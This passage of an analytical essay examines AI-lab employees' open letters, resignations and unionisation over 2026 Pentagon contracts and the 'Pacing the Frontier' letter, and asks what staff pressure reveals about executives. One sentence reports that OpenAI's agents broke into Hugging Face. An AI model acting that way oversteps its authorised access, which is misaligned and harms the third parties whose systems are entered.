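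The contract says Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. However, legal experts quoted in Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) think this places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, read the terms as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that hinder lawful government use.

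Anthropic kept refusing, and the government cancelled its contracts and applied the supply-chain label. When Anthropic sued, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting it. Publicly helping a competitor in court is bolder than signing a letter anonymously, although a chief scientist can do so at less risk than most people.

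### Those who resigned over military work

Some employees resigned. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the Pentagon deal and said the red lines "deserved more deliberation than they got". She objected to the haste but didn't accuse anyone of lying.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent Google's deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he recounts that senior management insisted Google wouldn't cave and that the company then quietly signed. The managers may have meant what they said and changed their minds under pressure, or others may have overruled them. Either way, colleagues who heard the same assurances could confirm or dispute his account of them. A letter with a thousand signers rarely contains anything so specific, because all of them have to agree on the text and most won't have witnessed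 the same events. The Right to Warn letter of 2024 also lacked specifics, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out at the time.

*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in London, stopped work the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October. She told the BBC that she is in principle barred from criticising Google for the rest of her life, and that colleagues fear retaliation and feel watched. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) reports the interview and Google's reply that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. If Liguori describes her contract correctly, the silence of other former DeepMind employees is hard to interpret, as was the silence of former OpenAI employees before 2024.

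DeepMind's staff have also sought a more permanent way to bargain. On 12 November two unions asked a British government body, the Central Arbitration Committee, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot on unionisation. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that about 1,000 staff would qualify for membership. A union official said management had ignored the staff, while the company said it had acted in good faith from the start.

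### "Pacing the Frontier"

The labs were much friendlier to *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter published on 28 July 2026. It warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down now, only that the US government back international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

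The letter had 1,134 signers on the first day and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) wrote *Open letters about AI development*. The signers included Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, but Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

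In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz praised the letter as about as strong as it could be while still attracting so many important signers. That also means people could sign it for very different reasons. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google researcher who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but who signed because a plan would be better than panic. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed because he thinks the labs must coordinate to slow down for humanity to survive.

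Mowshowitz also reproduces an early estimate by Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, of the share of each company's staff who had signed.

| Company | Signers | Staff, according to LinkedIn | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The staff numbers are rough because LinkedIn counts anybody who lists a company on their profile, which can include contractors and people who have left. Its July figure for Anthropic is higher than the 5,300 employees the company had when it listed in November, so the true share there was probably somewhat above 9.8%. The Google figure is even less reliable because 10,219 people can only be a small part of Google, while the list gives the employer of most of these signers simply as Google, and at least one works on Google Cloud. The 199 signers are about 0.1%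 of the whole parent company's staff.

A larger share of staff probably signed at Anthropic than at OpenAI, since Anthropic had more signers and a much smaller workforce. This doesn't show that Anthropic's staff are more independent, because their chief executive had also signed, so signing put them on the same side as him.

At Meta, signing the same letter meant publicly disagreeing with the head of the company. On the day it came out, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained that the rival labs' public statements were "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Meta's 62 early signatures are therefore better evidence of staff willingness to disagree with leadership than the 500 or so from Anthropic.

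### Why an executive's signature says little about honesty

A chief executive who signs a letter like *Pacing the Frontier* gives up almost nothing, because the letter asks the US government to act and every lab can carry on as before until it does. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the signers run these companies and "could just stop". The letter's reasonable answer is that a lab that stops alone may only hand its lead to a less careful competitor. But both an executive who sincerely believes that and one who mainly wants to look responsible would sign. Critics also suspect the big labs of wanting rules that would keep smaller rivals out, which is unproven but would give even a cynical executive a reason to sign.

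Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of honest lab leaders and 60% of dishonest ones would sign such a letter. Someone who was 80% sure a leader was honest should then be about 82% sure after seeing the leader's signature.

Altman's own record is a good reason not to put much more weight on signatures on open letters. Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that in May 2023 Altman had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Six months later, the board dismissed him for a lack of candour. Altman may well have been sincere about extinction, but an outsider can't infer from that whether he was honest with his directors.

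Endorsing a letter also commits a company to little. OpenAI also signed a letter that summer in favour of models that anyone can download. The two letters don't strictly contradict each other, but any government would find it hard to pace the development of models that are available to everyone.

Signing the letter did not mean that staff were content with their leaders. The list of signers from the first day, which akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*, includes Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher now at Anthropic. In a 2025 court filing, Markov had called Altman a "person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees". The list also includes Jacob Coxon, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, all of whom had resigned in protest by the end of October.

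The letter is much better evidence about the technology. Many signers work on automating research and could see how fast that work was progressing, and METR's measurement at Anthropic that autumn suggests they were right to expect an acceleration.

### How to read a staff letter

Outsiders can learn more from a staff letter by asking what signers risked or lost by signing, whether it went against their own interests, what they knew that the public didn't, how many people declined to sign, and how many signers gave their names. The table covers these questions for the two letters.

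| Test | *We Will Not Be Divided* | *Pacing the Frontier* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of signing | Some risk of annoying an employer in the middle of a negotiation | Very low at Anthropic and OpenAI, higher at Meta |
| Against the signers' interests? | Somewhat, since their companies could lose a large customer | Unclear, since a slowdown could hurt their shares but rules could also hold back competitors |
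| Inside knowledge | Little about the negotiations | A lot about the speed of AI research, but nothing in particular about the leaders' honesty |
| How many declined | Unknown | Unknown, though about 90% of Anthropic's staff and 97% of OpenAI's hadn't signed by the first evening |
| Names public | About half, when the total was 450 | 867 of the first 1,134, or 76% |

The number who declined is the hardest to find out, because organisers publish the names of those who signed but not of those they asked. Many of the 97% of OpenAI employees who didn't sign may not have heard of the letter on its first day. In November 2023, about the same percentage signed a letter calling for Altman's return within a day, when their jobs and shares seemed to depend on it. Employees presumably don't care thirty times as much about Altman as about the pace of AI, so the count can depend more on how urgent a letter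 feels and how hard colleagues push it than on what people believe.

The share of anonymous signers is a rough measure of how dangerous staff think it is to sign. About half the signers of the letter on military use were anonymous, compared with about a quarter for *Pacing the Frontier*, which chief executives supported. But fear of management can't be the whole explanation, since 267 people still stayed anonymous on the second letter. They may have worried about online abuse, or about what the US government would think of them.

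By these tests, *We Will Not Be Divided* is better evidence than the other letter that staff will say things that are inconvenient for their employers. Neither letter is good evidence about whether the leaders are honest, because neither group of signers claimed to know this.

### Whether scarce researchers constrain executives

Letters are only one way for staff to apply pressure. In October 2026 Curi reported in Axios that a small group of elite researchers had gained extraordinary influence over OpenAI and other labs, because the companies can't build better models without them. An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such researchers.

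Her best example is that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits.

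OpenAI says that it has plenty of internal debate, but that "what we're seeing in our own technology" ultimately drives its positions. The timing fits OpenAI's account and the researchers' account equally well, since the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and researchers who saw the same incidents became more worried too. Both sides also have a motive to favor their own account. Employees like to think that they made a difference, and executives don't want to encourage another campaign by saying that the last one worked. People close to the companies told Curi that executives had also started to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it.

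The cancelled donation is the stronger evidence of the researchers' influence. They had criticised the group it would have funded, and the speed of AI progress doesn't obviously explain why Brockman would stop funding that group. Cancelling the donation was also an easy concession, since it saved $25 million.

Staff face a harder test when they oppose something leaders badly want, and their record there is mixed. In 2018 protests by Google's staff helped persuade the company not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. In 2026 Google signed its classified contract despite staff opposition. OpenAI also signed one, then tightened the terms after objections from staff, customers and the press, though outsiders can't tell how much the staff contributed.

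A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Layoffs had also weakened staff. Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and that the government had punished Anthropic for refusing. A DeepMind researcher spoke of using "the little leverage that exists", which suggests that scientists have less power than Curi describes. Both could be right if the power belongs to a few dozen people every lab wants to hire, rather than to the hundreds who sign letters. That power may also shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

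Judging from this evidence, researchers probably have real influence at OpenAI, mainly over decisions where executives lose little by giving way or were already undecided.

### Bargaining over what staff can see

Even if the researchers are as powerful as Curi suggests, they can only bargain over things they know about. Brockman's donations and the state bills were public, so an employee could form an opinion about them by reading the news. The researchers' influence on open policy was useful, but it isn't the same as discovering something leaders have hidden.

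The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said that many colleagues still didn't know about Google's contract a week after the company signed it, because it had never clearly announced the deal internally. Some hadn't heard of the letter against it either. They worked at the lab that builds the models, and the press had already reported the deal. They would have been much less likely to learn about a side agreement that nobody had leaked.

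Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have only limited knowledge of how the Pentagon uses its AI. If so, Google's leaders might give false assurances without realising it, and staff would have no internal records to show that the assurances were wrong.

Researchers could use their bargaining power to get better access. The DeepMind researcher hoped that staff could at least push the leadership to commit to more transparency. OpenAI's researchers could ask for a few employees outside the executives' control to read the whole Pentagon contract and tell their colleagues whether the company had described it accurately. The company might have to withhold classified details, and these employees would need some legal expertise. But they could check Altman's claims about the red lines against the text, which none of the letters made possible.
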